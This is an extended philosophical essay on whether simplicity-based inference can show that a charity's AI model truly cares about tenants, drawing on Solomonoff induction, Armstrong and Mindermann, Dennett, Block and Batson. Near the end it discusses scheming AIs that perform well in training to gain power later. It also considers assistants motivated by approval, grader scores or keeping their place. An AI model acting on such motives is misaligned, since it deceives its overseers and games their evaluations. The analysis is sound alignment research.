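In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for a short record, one can choose a language to favour any continuation one likes. They think the problem fades as the record grows, and they suggest adding prior knowledge to the start of the record. An observer who started with all of science would have a very long record before the first tenant wrote. This is a good defence against an odd language fixed in advance, but it does not exclude one designed after seeing both the record and the background knowledge.

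*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a stricter custom among mathematicians who study Kolmogorov complexity, whose theorems always hold whichever universal machine one chooses. The paper proposes applying the same standard to its own theory's predictions. By this standard, no finite record can establish that a caring motive has a shorter description than the rule set, since changing the machine can reverse which is shorter.

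Ray Solomonoff published the best-developed theory of prediction from simplicity in 1964. It averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses that a computer could in principle work through, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Its defenders say that different choices of programming language lead to the same predictions in the long run, and that although the theory is uncomputable, people can use computable approximations. Neth, in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), argues that these two claims conflict, because different computable approximations do not always converge. A defender must therefore either insist on convergence and accept a method that nobody can carry out, or use an approximation and accept that the choice of language may matter however much data comes in.

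Any estimate the charity could make would be an approximation, so it would depend on the language used. Even guaranteed convergence would not limit how far two observers using different languages could disagree after one year.

Sterkenburg goes further and doubts that the preference for simplicity does any work in Solomonoff's theory. Suppose an observer predicts the assistant's replies by averaging the forecasts of many hypotheses, giving hypothesis i a starting weight wᵢ. The average must assign the record at least wᵢ times the probability that hypothesis i assigns it. In bits, this becomes

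−log₂ P_average(D) ≤ −log₂ Pᵢ(D) − log₂ wᵢ.

If care starts with a weight of one in a thousand, encoding the messages with the observer's forecasts will never take more than about ten bits beyond what care's own forecasts would need, however many messages arrive. Sterkenburg calls this property dominance, and it makes the theory's predictions reliable in the long run. The derivation requires every weight to be above zero, but short hypotheses need not have larger weights than long ones. Sterkenburg also shows that one can define the same class of predictors without mentioning program length, and asks what Ockham's razor then adds. Ten years earlier, in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) had argued that the theory's supposed simplicity is an assumption of effectiveness, roughly that the data have a pattern a computer could generate.

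This criticism is convincing about the long run, but it doesn't settle whether favouring short hypotheses helps early on, when the starting weights still affect the forecasts. It would help if the world's patterns happened to have short descriptions in the observer's language, but that is a claim about the world and needs evidence.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

These convergence results all concern predictions. If care and a complete set of rules predict the same reply to every possible message, no amount of data can distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann start from this point, with an observer who already knows the agent's whole policy, π, and wants to know what the agent is trying to achieve.

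In their model, a reward function R gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner p takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains the agent's skill, biases and habitual mistakes. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's policy π if p(R) = π.

Every reward function R is compatible with π, because a planner can ignore its input and return π. Armstrong used this consequence as the title of an informal version of the argument, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*. An observer therefore needs some further ground for preferring one planner-reward pair to another. Armstrong and Mindermann use three "degenerate" pairs that fit any behaviour to show that the obvious candidate, preferring the shorter pair, fails.

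| Pair | Planner | Reward | What it would mean for the charity's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | It wants nothing, and simply replies as it does |
| (p_g, R_π) | Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other | It wants only to send exactly the replies it sends |
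| (−p_g, −R_π) | Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other | It dislikes exactly the replies it sends, and always does what it dislikes most |

The indifferent pair is less silly than the other two. It is a good description of an assistant that has no goal and looks up its replies in a list, so it is close to a mathematical version of the rule-set hypothesis.

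### Why the degenerate pairs are so short

The proof assumes a language in which certain basic operations take few bits. These include applying a planner to a reward, turning a policy into a planner that ignores its input, attaching a reward of zero, and reversing the signs of a planner and a reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a language reasonable. The assumption excludes a language designed to make these operations take many bits.

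Take any pair (p, R) that is compatible with the behaviour. Applying p to R produces π, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a.

Turning π into the indifferent planner and attaching a reward of zero takes another short addition:

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + b.

Together these give K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b. The inequality holds for every compatible pair, including the shortest, so the indifferent pair is within a + b bits of the minimum.

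The greedy pair needs a different second step. Its reward, R_π, is a short program that returns 1 if a given action is the one π takes and 0 otherwise. The greedy planner loops through the available actions and keeps the one with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair adds a minus sign to both the reward and the planner.

Reversal is cheap for sensible pairs too. The planner −p is defined as the one that treats any reward R as p would treat −R. Hence

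(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π,

and the reversed pair produces exactly the same behaviour. Its length is at most K(p, R) + d, where d is the cost of writing the reversal. Reversing twice restores the original, so the original is also at most d bits longer than its reverse. Neither can be much shorter than the other.

Let R be the tenants' welfare and p a competent planner. Together they describe a caring assistant. The reversed pair describes an assistant that wants to harm the tenants but always plans exactly backwards. It gives the mother the emergency number because it wants her and the baby to be cold, and it arranges the deaf tenant's repair in writing because it wants to harm that tenant too. If the emergency line moved, this assistant would look for other help, just as a caring one would. The two pairs predict the same behavior in every possible situation, so successful predictions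 can't distinguish them either.

As a calculation, "does whatever causes least harm" is just care with two minus signs, but the difference matters when someone acts on a conclusion about what the assistant wants. Suppose the charity decides to repair the assistant's planning. The repair will help tenants if the assistant wants them to do well and makes occasional mistakes, but it would be a disaster if the assistant wants them to suffer and has been failing.

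Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to measure the risk. The regret of a policy is the value it loses compared with the best policy for a given reward. An agent that knows nothing about the true reward can't find a safe policy, because for every policy there is some reward under which that policy's regret is at least half the worst possible regret.

They also conjecture that, for human beings, the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones, so simplicity favours the degenerate ones. A sensible account of a person has to separate her goals from her mistakes, which takes a lot of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for goods. An account of such a person would have to specify how strong this bias is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People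 in different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, so the behaviour alone does not determine which account to give.

The charity would face this difficulty in the 5% of situations where care predicts the wrong action. If most of those situations involved damp, the assistant might be bad at planning repairs for damp, or it might care less about damp than about cold. The evidence for the conjecture is qualitative and rests partly on the fact that many people have failed to find a simple method for separating goals from mistakes. The theorems about degenerate pairs do not depend on the conjecture.

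### The policy is never much longer than the motive

The first inequality in the proof, K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a, weakens the case for care the most. Suppose that in the worked example, adding 20 bits to the 350 for the objective and planner is enough to make the program run the planner on each of the 1,024 situations and print the results. The resulting 370-bit program prints the complete table of actions, which took 2,048 bits to write out case by case. Both descriptions need the same 374 bits for exceptions, so the totals are 724 bits for care and 744 for the table. In a general programming language, then, the description of care can be shorter than that of the policy by a few bits at most, but it can be longer by any amount, because an account of what an agent wants may contain far more information than its behaviour does.

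Premise 2, the claim that care is shorter than any adequate rule set, therefore gives care a large advantage only if the rules must be a list. This requirement prevents the rules from using a kind of compression that care is allowed to use.

A defender can reasonably object that the 370-bit program contains an account of welfare, so it is not a rule set as the hypothesis defines one. A critic will answer that the program uses this account only to produce the table, and that an assistant could follow the finished table without one. They then disagree about what the assistant contains, and the lengths are the same on either view.

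The defender might also be content with care's remaining lead of 20 bits, or about a million to one under the simplicity prior. But the two objections reinforce each other here, because a minor change of notation can erase a lead this small. A language with a one-digit command for "print the planner's whole policy" would remove nearly all of the 20 bits, and it would be much less peculiar than the language with the 40 rules built in.

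The proof may seem to establish too much, because a parallel argument applies to physics. Physicists explain what happens with laws and starting conditions. One could instead propose a "law" that ignores the starting conditions and just lists everything that happens. The shortest program for this list is at most slightly longer than the laws and starting conditions together, yet few people conclude that physicists have no reason to believe in laws. Perhaps a difference of a few bits is stronger evidence than critics think, or perhaps physicists also rely on something besides length, such as experience of which kinds of law have worked before. Either way, the parallel doesn't show that length alone can identify a motive.

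Counting computing time as well as length does not help identify the motive. One such measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the number of bits. The indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy itself, so it stays near the minimum. The greedy planner has to run the policy once for each possible action. With four actions, this takes about four times as long and adds about two bits, and Armstrong and Mindermann show how to avoid even this increase.

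They also consider limiting the complexity of only one half of the pair. A limit on the reward still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and a limit on the planner still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow an agent that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half, which is no more believable.

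### What has to be added to simplicity

Some defenders want to restrict the language to natural ones, and Müller looked for a neutral way to do so. His awkward computer needs one bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary computer needs about a million bits to imitate the awkward one. He therefore proposed that unnatural computers are those that are hard for other computers to imitate, and studied a random walk in which universal computers keep imitating one another. If the walk settled into stable proportions, natural computers would be the ones it visited most, but he proved that it never settles. He also argued that any attempt of this kind will leave some arbitrariness, because one can always rename the objects that the programs describe and get an equally good system. Goodman's "grue" is a similar renaming.

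Other proposals have not solved the problem. One could accept only languages with a short interpreter on some reference machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that this just moves the choice to the reference machine. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) tries to make "natural" precise by testing whether different models of computation give the same relative complexities. Success would weaken the objection from language dependence but would not affect Armstrong and Mindermann's result, since their proof already assumes a reasonable language.

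The language would favour care by a wide margin only if it had short words for welfare and competent planning, and long ones for everything that imitates them. English may be somewhat like this. Someone who adopts such a language for independent reasons, perhaps because it has explained other people well, can still argue from simplicity within it, but most of the support for care then comes from those reasons. If they chose the language only because it makes care short to describe, the argument is circular.

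A different reply is to assume that agents are usually good at getting what they want. A comment under *reward learning summary*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests making this precise by scoring each planner by the average reward it earns on randomly chosen goals, with simple goals more likely to be chosen, and treating higher-scoring planners as more probable. The comment calls this an evolutionary prior.

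If planners are judged by competence instead of length, an assistant that always gets things backwards would score terribly, and the indifferent planner would do poorly because it behaves the same way whatever its goal. The greedy planner is harder to rule out, since it does well whenever the best immediate action is also best in the long run. But its reward has to contain everything the caring planner would have worked out, which in the worked example might take up to about 350 bits, compared with 150 for welfare. When planners are judged this way, the length of the goal can again count heavily.

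Simplicity still matters in this reply, but only after we assume competence. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that nobody can derive them from behaviour alone. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about what others want and where others go wrong. The comment's reason for its prior, that capable planners are more likely to exist, is a claim about how agents come about.

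That suggests using what is known about how this agent was made. Suppose the charity tried several versions of the assistant and kept the one that left tenants best off. This process would hardly ever produce an assistant that wanted harm and always failed, because its mistakes would have to match its wishes perfectly. But it could quite easily produce one that followed good rules. The agent's history is therefore good evidence against the reversed pair but much weaker evidence against the indifferent one, which is the pair that matters in the dispute over care.

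Knowing more about an agent's design can distinguish between goals that explain its behaviour equally well. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with two particular cards, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, and two goals that are exact opposites in this situation could explain her choice. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand.

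If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when that chance is below one half, she seems to want him to win. These inferences hold only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" in the procedure really represents her chance of winning. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would be enough to infer someone's preferences. Byrnes guessed that it would not, unless one also had a way to infer the person's beliefs, preferences and biases from a snapshot of the brain.

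Evidence about an agent's history or design is not evidence from simplicity unless the process that produced the agent has an inductive bias towards short solutions, as neural network training may. That process would also determine the language in which length is measured, because its bias would be towards solutions that are short in the terms it uses to build them.

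## Whether a shorter description says anything about what is inside the system

Suppose the charity knew what its assistant would reply to every possible message. Those replies could still come from either a caring assistant or one that only looks up its answers. Some philosophers of mind hold that if concern for tenants is the best compact description of everything the assistant does, then it cares, and there is nothing more to find out. Others hold that a process without any care could produce the same conduct, so the charity would have to look inside the assistant.

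### Dennett's real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defends the first kind of view for beliefs and desires in general. He explains what makes a pattern real using six pictures of 900 dots each. A program made five black bars in each picture by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, while adding varying amounts of random noise. Anyone can send such a picture dot by dot, in 900 bits, or send "ten black, ten white, and so on" followed by a list of the dots that break the pattern. For Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

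By the method used earlier for the assistant's exceptions, marking the wrong dots takes about 73 bits if 1% of all the dots are wrong, and about 730 if a quarter are. Both totals leave room for a brief description of the bars within the 900 bits needed to list every dot, so the pattern is real even in the second case. If half the dots are wrong, marking them takes all 900 bits and no pattern remains. Dennett draws the same conclusion about his noisiest picture, although the program that printed it also printed the others.

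Dennett does not discuss care for people's welfare, but his test extends to it easily. After 500 situations in the worked example, describing the replies using the care hypothesis took about half as many bits as listing them. By Dennett's standard that is a real pattern, and an assistant that fits it cares about tenants, with no further fact needed to make that true.

This doesn't make every attractive story about an agent true. Astrologers also describe patterns, but Dennett notes that nobody has become rich by betting on them. People who explain one another by beliefs and desires, however, regularly make correct predictions. They can predict that someone will duck when a brick comes at him, which they could not hope to do by tracing the light and the nerve signals. Dennett also denies that such patterns lack causal power. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign should draw a bigger crowd in New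 York than in Tokyo, and what passers-by think it means predicts the crowd better than the colour of its lettering.

Two people can find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones bets with a simple pattern and puts up with frequent errors. Brown has found some order in those errors, so he uses a longer description and is wrong only about 5% of the time. Brown may call his pattern more real, but Jones can answer that he is getting just as rich with less work. Dennett thinks there may be no grounds for calling either wrong. Which description is better depends on how much errors matter and how much effort one can spare.

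Care and the rules are related in much the same way in the worked example. The caring motive and its planner are shorter than the 40 rules but sometimes wrong, whereas the rules make no errors. Both descriptions are shorter than the full table, even with the exceptions included, so both patterns are real by Dennett's test. His view therefore allows us to say that the assistant cares, but it can't show that the assistant cares *rather than* follows rules unless the two descriptions predict different replies.

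Different predictions may not settle which interpretation is true. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones interpreting a woman called Ella and disagreeing even about whether she will kill herself. If each is sometimes right where the other is wrong, and neither can improve by studying his mistakes, Dennett holds that no deeper fact makes one account of her beliefs the true one. But he allows that an interpretation can fail if its defenders have to keep inventing excuses for it. Someone who stuck to the 40 rules would soon be in that position if the care hypothesis kept predicting the replies to new kinds of message.

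Jerry Fodor, one of Dennett's main opponents, thought that beliefs were real only if the pattern in people's behaviour matched a pattern of structures in their brains. Dennett answers with a second set of pictures, made by a program that scattered black dots around five centres, then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line and gave them all the colour of the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, though the program contained no instruction to print ten black dots and then ten white. A close look at the edges can distinguish these bars from those in the first set, but Dennett thinks it can be rational to ignore the difference. On this view, a thousand small habits could together make an assistant caring, just as a bird's wing can suit the laws of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

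### Block's lookup machine

Ten years earlier, Ned Block had argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. He claimed that two systems could respond identically to anything anyone might say to them, even though only one was intelligent. His example is a machine that takes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a computer.

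English has a finite number of words, so people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a team that writes out every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine picks from the conversations that begin with those three lines, and it continues this way for the hour. The machine would pass the Turing test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because any intelligence in the replies is that of the people who wrote them.

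Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. But he thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no authors to copy, because all it does is search and repeat.

Block also does not require every intelligent being to work as humans do. He describes Martians who talk and trade with us but whose minds process information differently, and he says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He excludes one kind of inner process without specifying which kinds are good enough. Someone could say the same about care. A warm person, a dutiful official and a well-designed program might all care by different means, while a machine that looked up its replies would only pass on the care of the staff who wrote them. Block argues only about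 thought and reason, so extending his argument to care needs separate support. The best support is that, under the care hypothesis, an agent's actions come from an objective, and a lookup table does not contain one.

### How large the table would be

Block's machine would need an enormous list. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, works out how long a conversation such a machine could sustain. He assumes that English carries one bit of information per character, which is a low estimate. At five characters a word and 200 words a minute, talk carries about 16.7 bits a second. A one-minute conversation could therefore go in roughly 2^1,000 ways, or about 10^301, and the machine needs an entry for each. Turned around, a memory of N bits lasts for

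t = log₂ N / 16.7 seconds.

Shieber first supposes a memory the size of the universe, with one bit in every cube a Planck length across (about 10^−35 metres), far denser than any real device. It would run out after 37 seconds of conversation. A memory with a radius of one mile and a terabit in each cubic centimetre would run out in less than six seconds. Doubling the memory adds only 0.06 seconds.

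Tenants' messages lead to the same problem. At Shieber's rate, a 40-word message carries about 200 bits, so there are about 10^60 such messages, and an exchange with three of them could go in about 10^180 ways. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) limits the judge in an hour-long test to 500 characters a turn, mostly in common words, but still counts about 10^367 possible inputs at each turn. He puts the whole table at about 10^17,500 entries for 50 turns, although his figures multiply out to more than 10^18,000.

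Block thought some version of the machine might be physically possible, but his argument required only that it be logically possible. His opponents were offering an account of what intelligence *is*, and a single conceivable exception refutes such an account. He is right about that, but the charity wants to know what is inside an actual assistant, so the size of the table matters a great deal. If the assistant has given sensible replies to thousands of freely written messages that nobody had foreseen, it did not get them from a complete table. Something inside it must use regularities in what people write and need.

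Hector Levesque (2009) makes a related argument with a simpler task than conversation. Suppose someone adds up any twenty ten-digit numbers by following a book he has memorised. A book that listed every answer would need 10^200 entries, so a book short enough to memorise must contain a method for adding, and a person who has memorised that method can add. The parallel with care is looser. Any correct method of adding must reach the same exact answers, but a crude set of rules might help tenants nearly as well as real concern would.

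Size is therefore evidence against a table, but it does not show what the assistant uses instead. A compact set of rules or a different simple motive would also fit inside the assistant. Some tables are small, though. The one in the worked example takes 2,048 bits, or 256 bytes, which is less than a short email. If the charity's staff reduced each message to ten facts before the assistant received it, a table would be an ordinary way to build the program.

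Dennett has accepted a condition on what happens inside a system. Responding to an early version of Block's paper in 1978, he proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block replied that this already gives up the idea that only behaviour matters. He also thought the condition would fail. If a system only has to postpone exponential growth, a cut-down version of Block's machine might qualify, and if it has to avoid that growth altogether, human beings might not qualify.

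### Three programs with the same replies

Three small programs for the charity can illustrate the disagreement. Each receives the ten yes/no facts and chooses one of the four actions. The first looks up its action in a table of 1,024 rows. The second goes through 40 rules and applies the first that fits. The third contains a description of what tenants need, estimates how the tenant would fare after each action, and picks the best action. Suppose engineers ran the third program on every situation and copied its choices, mistakes included, into the other two, so that all three give identical replies.

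| Program | What it stores | If someone changes one stored item | If messages include an eleventh fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,024 actions | One situation gets a different reply | It needs another 1,024 rows |
| Rule list | 40 rules | Up to 128 situations change, for a rule with three conditions | It needs new rules wherever the fact matters |
| Welfare calculation | An account of tenants' needs and a planner | Replies about boilers, damp and broken lifts may all change | It needs to know how the fact affects tenants |

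All three programs give the same replies, so the shortest description of those replies is also the same, and Dennett's test gives the same result for each program. Block would treat the first as a small version of his machine. His argument doesn't settle the second, because he never says how rich the processing has to be.

The differences would matter to the charity even if it never received a surprising message. If the assistant gave too little weight to older tenants' health, one correction to the third program could fix all the affected replies, while in the table someone would have to find and change each affected row. Dennett can accept this. He grants that people can always set goals aside and study a system's design, which takes more work but predicts more of what the system does. He would presumably say that the three programs differ in design but are alike in caring. To that extent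 the dispute is about the word "care". But the care hypothesis is a claim about where the behaviour comes from, and taken literally, it is true only of the third program, even though the short description that mentions welfare fits the replies of all three equally well.

McDermott questions whether a sharp line can be drawn between a program that models a mind and Block's table. He assumes that a computer could model an entire human mind, then rewrites the model in the kind of small steps that software engineers use to make programs faster. One step, for example, replaces a repeated instruction with several copies written out in order. Because an hour-long test limits the number of repetitions, the process ends in a vast tree of "if" statements that amounts to Block's table. No step changes the program's replies, and McDermott finds no plausible step at which the intelligence disappears.

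One could rewrite the welfare calculation as the 1,024-row table in the same way, a row at a time, with each step replacing a reply the program would have worked out with one stored beforehand. McDermott's argument makes it hard to believe in a sharp boundary between the two, but a gradual change can still be large. By the end, the program no longer contains an account of what tenants need that anyone could correct.

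### When a list of rules becomes a welfare calculation

Any assistant that handles freely written messages must lie somewhere between the table and the full calculation. Rule lists get shorter by sharing parts. In a simple case McDermott describes, a judge gives his name, says he will ask about it later, and then does. A table needs a separate branch for every possible name, but a program that stores the name needs only one branch, which copies it into the reply.

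The charity's rules could share parts in the same way. Suppose 12 of the 40 rules apply only when there is an infant in the home and the heating is off. If the list defines that pair once, as a new yes/no variable, each of the 12 rules becomes about four bits shorter, which saves about 50 bits in total. Defining the variable adds about 12 bits, and choosing every other condition from eleven items instead of ten adds about 15 more. The new list is about 23 bits shorter, and it now contains an internal variable for something like "baby at risk from cold".

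The engineers could then add variables for danger to health, loss of money and urgency, a score that combines them, and finally one rule that picks the action with the best score. The program would now have an objective and a planner, although none of the original rules referred to welfare as a goal. Compressing the rules can therefore turn them into the caring motive they were supposed to be an alternative to. This fits the earlier finding that a motive is never much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour it produces.

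A natural place to draw the line is where the program acquires a reusable variable for welfare, one that depends on many kinds of fact and affects many kinds of action. The variable for cold babies is far too narrow to qualify. Engineers can test this proposal by changing the variable and seeing whether replies about damp, debts and leases all shift in the direction that a change in the tenant's welfare would require.

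Such a variable is not enough for care, however. A fraudster needs a good idea of what would hurt his victims, and the assistant that wants to harm tenants but always plans backwards would also use an estimate of their welfare. To care, the program must choose actions because they raise the variable, and the variable must track welfare itself, not something that usually goes with it, such as whether the tenant will say thank you.

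A harder case comes from another of Block's examples, a robot whose computer contains a description of your psychology and works out what you would say to each question. Block doubts that the robot thinks your thoughts, though he admits that his argument is incomplete. Similarly, an assistant might predict what a particular kind-hearted caseworker would write and send that. It would probably need a variable for tenants' welfare to predict her, and if engineers changed that variable, all the replies that should depend on it would change. But if the charity replaced her with a callous caseworker and updated the assistant's description to match, the assistant would become callous too.

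Whether care requires a shared variable depends on the view one takes. Dennett's example of the bird's wing suggests that it does not. If the behaviour has to come from a single objective, it is hard to see how a program could do without a shared variable, but programs can meet this condition to different degrees. For example, an assistant might use one variable for everything to do with cold, damp and illness, and fixed rules for leases and debts. The most accurate description would then be that it cares about tenants' health and follows rules about their money.

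### "Motivation" as a model of behaviour

Some AI researchers define motivation in a way that sets the question aside. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published a theory of how training selects an AI's motivations, in which a motivation favours actions expected to lead to a particular result. They offer this as a model of the AI's inputs and outputs that helps predict its decisions, and they don't claim that the AI contains any mechanism shaped like a motivation or a belief. Their definition can cover any behaviour. It counts a preference for a closing bracket after an opening one as a motivation, and it allows a separate motivation in each context to do exactly what the AI does there, which closely resembles the greedy planner with a reward fitted to its behaviour.

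In this sense, tenants' welfare motivates all three of the charity's programs if that description predicts their replies well. This usage is convenient for forecasting, but saying that a model "is motivated by welfare" does not describe what is in its network. Mallen and Shlegeris also discuss the computations inside an AI, and suggest measuring a computation's influence by how much removing it would change the AI's choices. That measure would again distinguish the programs, because removing the account of tenants' needs would disrupt the third program's replies on every subject, while the table has no such account to remove.

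## The objection that other simple motives explain the same help

Even if the assistant's replies to unforeseen messages have convinced everyone at the housing charity that it doesn't follow a list of rules, it may not care about tenants. It might want their approval, a high score from whatever system grades its replies, or some further end that helping them serves, such as keeping its place at the charity. Each of these motives takes few words to state, and a competent planner could work out from any of them how to help a deaf tenant with a broken boiler. The case for care depends on the premise that no third explanation does better on the same record. These motives threaten that premise more than the assistant that wants harm and always plans backwards does, because many real people help others for such reasons.

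### Egoism and the number of ultimate motives

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in people for centuries. Psychological egoism is the claim that people want only their own good for its own sake, and want other people's good only as a means to it. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) defines altruism as a motivational state with the ultimate goal of increasing another's welfare, where an ultimate goal is one that a person seeks as an end in itself. By this definition, a comforting hug can be altruistic even if it involves no sacrifice, and a martyr's sacrifice may not be altruistic, since the martyr may want admiration or a reward in the next life. Helpers can also enjoy helping and still be altruistic, because people are usually pleased when they reach a goal, even if pleasure wasn't the goal.

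Simplicity seems to favour egoism, which explains everything people do with one kind of ultimate motive. Its opponents need two, because they agree that people are often selfish. Batson and Shaw defend altruism but concede that egoism is simpler, and reply that fitting the facts matters more. So the preference for short explanations, which supported a caring motive over an exhaustive rule set, appears to count against a caring motive in the case psychologists have studied most.

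Elliott Sober, who had defended simplicity with Malcolm Forster, and the biologist David Sloan Wilson concede less in their 1998 book *Unto Others*. They object that this argument counts desires but leaves out beliefs. A woman who helps her neighbour out of altruism wants him to be well and sees how to bring that about. An egoist must also believe that his being well will benefit her. Egoism therefore requires one fewer desire but one more belief, and it is not obvious which takes more bits to describe. If the egoist needs a separate belief for each kind of help, the altruistic explanation could easily be shorter. If one general belief is enough, such as "helping people I pity makes me feel better", the two explanations would be about the same length.

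Sober and Wilson also argue that evolution probably produced some altruism. A parent who looks after her child only to relieve her own distress will neglect it whenever she doesn't feel distressed, so natural selection should favour parents who also want the child to be well. But the selfish parent would do just as well if she reliably felt distressed whenever she believed the child was in need.

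### Experiments on escape

Batson and Shaw use a story about two colleagues to show how to tell an ultimate goal from a means. One morning Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive to Frank, who has money. He wonders whether she likes him or just wants him to take her to a concert. After lunch she finds two concert tickets from her father in her mail, and she walks coolly past Frank to invite John. Her attentiveness that morning fitted both motives, and her behavior could distinguish between them only once she could get to the concert without Frank.

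Batson and his colleagues applied the same logic to people who feel sympathy for someone in pain, which these psychologists call empathy. One egoistic explanation is that people help because watching the pain is unpleasant and helping stops it. In a typical experiment, participants watched a "worker" who seemed to be reacting badly to electric shocks, and they could offer to take the remaining shocks themselves. The experimenters told some participants that they would have to keep watching if they refused, and told others that they would see no more. They also measured or manipulated how much empathy participants felt.

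Walking away relieves the participant's discomfort as well as helping does, but it does nothing for the worker. The two explanations therefore make different predictions in one of the four conditions:

| | Escape is difficult | Escape is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | Both predict much helping | Both predict little helping |
| High empathy | Both predict much helping | Relief of distress predicts little helping; altruism predicts much |

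In more than half a dozen experiments with this design, easy escape reduced helping only among participants who felt mainly anxious and upset rather than sympathetic, as altruism predicts.

Other selfish motives could still explain the help, and the desire for approval is an obvious one. In two studies that Batson and Shaw describe, students could help a lonely young woman. Some believed both she and the experimenter would learn of a refusal, and others believed nobody would. Students who felt more empathy helped more, even when they believed a refusal would stay secret.

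Guilt is harder to remove, because it stays with people wherever they go. In one study, participants who volunteered to take a victim's shocks had to pass a qualifying test first. Some were told that most students passed, and others that most failed. Anyone who only wanted a clear conscience could volunteer for the hard test and then not try. Participants with little empathy did worse when they were told the test was hard, but those with a lot of empathy did better. Another study tested whether people help in order to feel good about having helped. Participants with high empathy felt as good when the victim escaped the shocks by chance as when they had prevented the shocks themselves.

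A subtler explanation is also consistent with all these results: people may help in order to share the other person's relief, which would feel just as good no matter who brought it about. Sober and Wilson think that the experiments refute only simple forms of egoism, and that more complex forms can always appeal to some inner reward. For example, a participant might help because she expects that the memory of walking out would trouble her. Batson replied in *Unto Others: A service... and a Disservice* (2000) that experiments had already ruled out the new explanations they offered, and that he knew of no plausible egoistic explanation of the evidence.

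If an egoist must name a particular reward, Batson has the stronger argument, because his group could then design a situation that separated that reward from the victim's welfare. If the egoist need only say that some reward exists, no experiment could count against his theory. Even so, the results support less than the care hypothesis claims. They suggest that concern for others is one human motive among several, and that people who feel little empathy often help for selfish reasons. The evidence also came from separating the possible rewards from the victim's welfare, rather than from counting motives.

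### What a simpler goal saves

The debate about AI began with a similar appeal to simplicity. In *Simplicity arguments* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the claim that training favours "schemers", AIs that perform well in training as a way of gaining power later. Many different long-term goals would give an AI a reason to do this. A training process biased towards simple goals could therefore select the simplest of them, which might be much simpler than the goal its developers intended.

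Carlsmith was responding partly to a toy analysis by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, which treats an AI's complexity as a sum:

complexity of the world model + complexity of the planning procedure + complexity of the goal.

The world model is everything the AI knows about how things are. Hubinger assumed that competing AIs have the same world model and planning procedure, so that only their goals differ in length.

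Carlsmith measured a goal's complexity by the number of a network's parameters, or weights, that it takes up, so a simpler goal saves parameters. Suppose that a network with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes at most about a million parameters, a millionth of the network. But a schemer still needs the concept of honesty, because it has to understand what its trainers want. It saves only the extra parameters needed to *pursue* honesty once the network already understands it. The relevant measure is therefore conditional complexity, written K(goal given world model).

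To estimate how many extra parameters a more complex goal needs, Carlsmith imagined a database of concepts and a goal that tells the model to pursue whatever is stored at a certain address. With 2^50 concepts, about a thousand trillion, an address needs no more than 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter and the intended goal's address is of roughly average length, the simplest alternative needs at most 50 fewer parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network. He offered this as an aid to intuition and expected the details to be tricky.

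His estimate compares schemers with other AIs, but the reasoning extends to care and approval. An assistant that seeks tenants' approval has to know what is good for them, since they tend to approve of repairs that work. A caring assistant has to know what annoys them, since a tenant who feels insulted may stop reading. Both assistants need both concepts, so the difference in length between the two motives is roughly the difference in how much description it takes to pick out each concept as the goal.

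A 50-bit difference is a negligible share of a trillion parameters, but under the simplicity prior it would make the shorter goal about 10^15 times as probable. Under the weaker prior, which counts each bit as a tenth of a bit, the ratio falls to 32. Carlsmith does not assume that a network's length fixes the probability that training picks it. He is most convinced by the idea that training favors simplicity because a compact algorithm frees parameters for other work. If that is the reason, saving 50 parameters in a trillion would hardly matter.

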